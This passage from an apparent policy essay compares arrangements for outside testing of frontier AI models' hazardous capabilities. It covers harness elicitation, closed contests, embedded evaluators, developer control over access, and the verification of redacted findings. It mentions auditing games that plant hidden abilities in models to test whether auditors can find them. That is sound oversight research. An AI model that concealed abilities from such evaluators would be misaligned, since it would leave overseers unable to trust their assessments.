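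Claude Code did badly in Cyber Apocalypse, largely because Palisade's set-up couldn't interact with outside machines. A harness that is excellent on one set of tasks can be nearly useless on another if it lacks a necessary tool. The benefit of tools and bigger budgets also varies by field. A web browser helped gpt-oss more in biology than in hacking, and bigger budgets kept raising scores on AISI's cyber tasks but not on medical questions.

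None of these experiments compared harmless tasks with hazardous ones in biology or chemistry, so the correlation there could be high or low. The cleared team could measure it by running all 20 harnesses, including the bad ones, on both kinds of task. AISI estimates that a long run of Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so running each harness ten times on hazardous tasks would cost about $17,000.

An organiser could raise the correlation by choosing harmless tasks that more closely resemble the hazardous ones, with the same tools and kinds of reasoning. But the winning harness would then be more useful to an attacker, and the person who built it at home would still have a copy. The best compromise is probably to use tasks that need general laboratory skill and have the cleared team add the specialised tools and knowledge.

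### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Independent teams | Depth of access | What stays secret | Cost | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed contest | Perhaps five | Helpful-only model, possibly with fine-tuning | Tasks, answers and methods | Perhaps £250,000–500,000 for the teams' time, plus vetting and computing | Teams are independent, but the developer must lend the model |
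| Government testing | One or two per model | Some models before release or with safeguards off, and classified knowledge | Most details of CBRN tests | Public money for permanent staff and secure premises | Independent funding, but access is mostly voluntary |
| Independent evaluators | A few, chosen by the developer | From a short test to employee-like access | Company secrets and hazardous details | Salaries, from donors and sometimes the developer | Depends on the contract and the source of funds |
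| Split design | Many on harmless tasks, one on hazardous tasks | Ordinary models for entrants, helpful-only for the cleared team | Hazardous tasks and results | Prizes or licences, plus the cleared team | Entrants are independent, but the cleared team needs the developer's model |

Of these designs, only a closed contest has several teams work on the hazardous task itself. The split design involves the most people, but only one team applies their ideas to the hazardous task. Either design could run on an open-weight model without a developer's permission, though the results would be weaker evidence about the strongest closed models.

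### Too few people, with similar ideas

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's arrangement with METR, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. John Strand, another security specialist in the article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell also preferred the arrangement to having none, but thought its findings should be treated as those of a pilot.

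More money would not quickly solve the shortage. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. This is a good argument for the split design, because someone like 0ca, who competed alone at NeuroGrid, might enter a contest even if they didn't want a job at METR or couldn't get a security clearance.

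Closed contests could also struggle to find teams. Publicity did not attract any of the start-ups that Palisade invited to its public contest. A secret contest would offer even less publicity, so the organiser would probably have to pay every team for its time, not just the winner. Five teams may be enough if they work in different ways, but they add much less if they all miss the same things.

Evaluators may well share one. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The technical links between evaluators matter more for elicitation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and AISI thanked METR for guidance on its 2024 bounty. People who advise one another and move between the same few employers are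 likely to try similar methods.

The forum accepts part of this criticism. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and others, asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements. Members of the same movement may also share politics but elicit a model's capabilities quite differently, and comparing their results would show whether they do.

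### Testing by invitation

Developers decide which outsiders get access. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". In practice, this leaves the choice to the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators faced an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

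Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 does not solve this. He imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from the company he is testing and fears he would lose both the job and any future invitation if he wrote a critical report. In his reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and the standard has no way to stop a company from using future access as leverage. SecureBio refuses money that depends on results, which removes one form of pressure, but a company can still choose another evaluator next time.

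The pressure is worse for small organisations that rely on companies for income. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would provide the initial money. Such a fund would reduce the financial pressure, but the companies would still control access to their models and, through the Forum, would have helped to set up the fund.

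Only a law could remove the need for consent. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including biological weapons and cyber security, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law. He and five other executives promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator in the White House accord they signed in September, but the accord is voluntary.

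A legal duty to admit evaluators would leave open who chooses them. If a regulator assigned them, as tax authorities assign inspectors, that would largely answer Bak-Coleman's objection about future invitations. But the evaluators would then depend on the government, whose own priorities might affect which abilities they test.

### Checking a secret result

Outsiders often have to take a closed test's findings on trust. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews, which concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were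 commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

METR's right to dispute redactions gives readers of its embedded work some protection, because they would at least learn if METR thought a removal was unjustified. They still could not judge the removed evidence themselves. A second cleared team could judge it if the organiser provided the same model and tasks but did not share the first team's methods. The two teams' agreement would be reassuring only to the extent that their methods differed.

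Each extra copy of the evidence is also another place to steal it from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that stored winning methods for hazardous tasks would be a more attractive target.

An organiser can test a panel's skill without revealing secrets by giving it models with deliberately hidden but harmless abilities, as Taylor and colleagues did in their auditing games. If a panel found the hidden ability in eight models out of ten, readers would have some reason to believe it when it found nothing in a real evaluation. They should give that result little weight if the panel had found only two, even if its members were senior and held high clearances.
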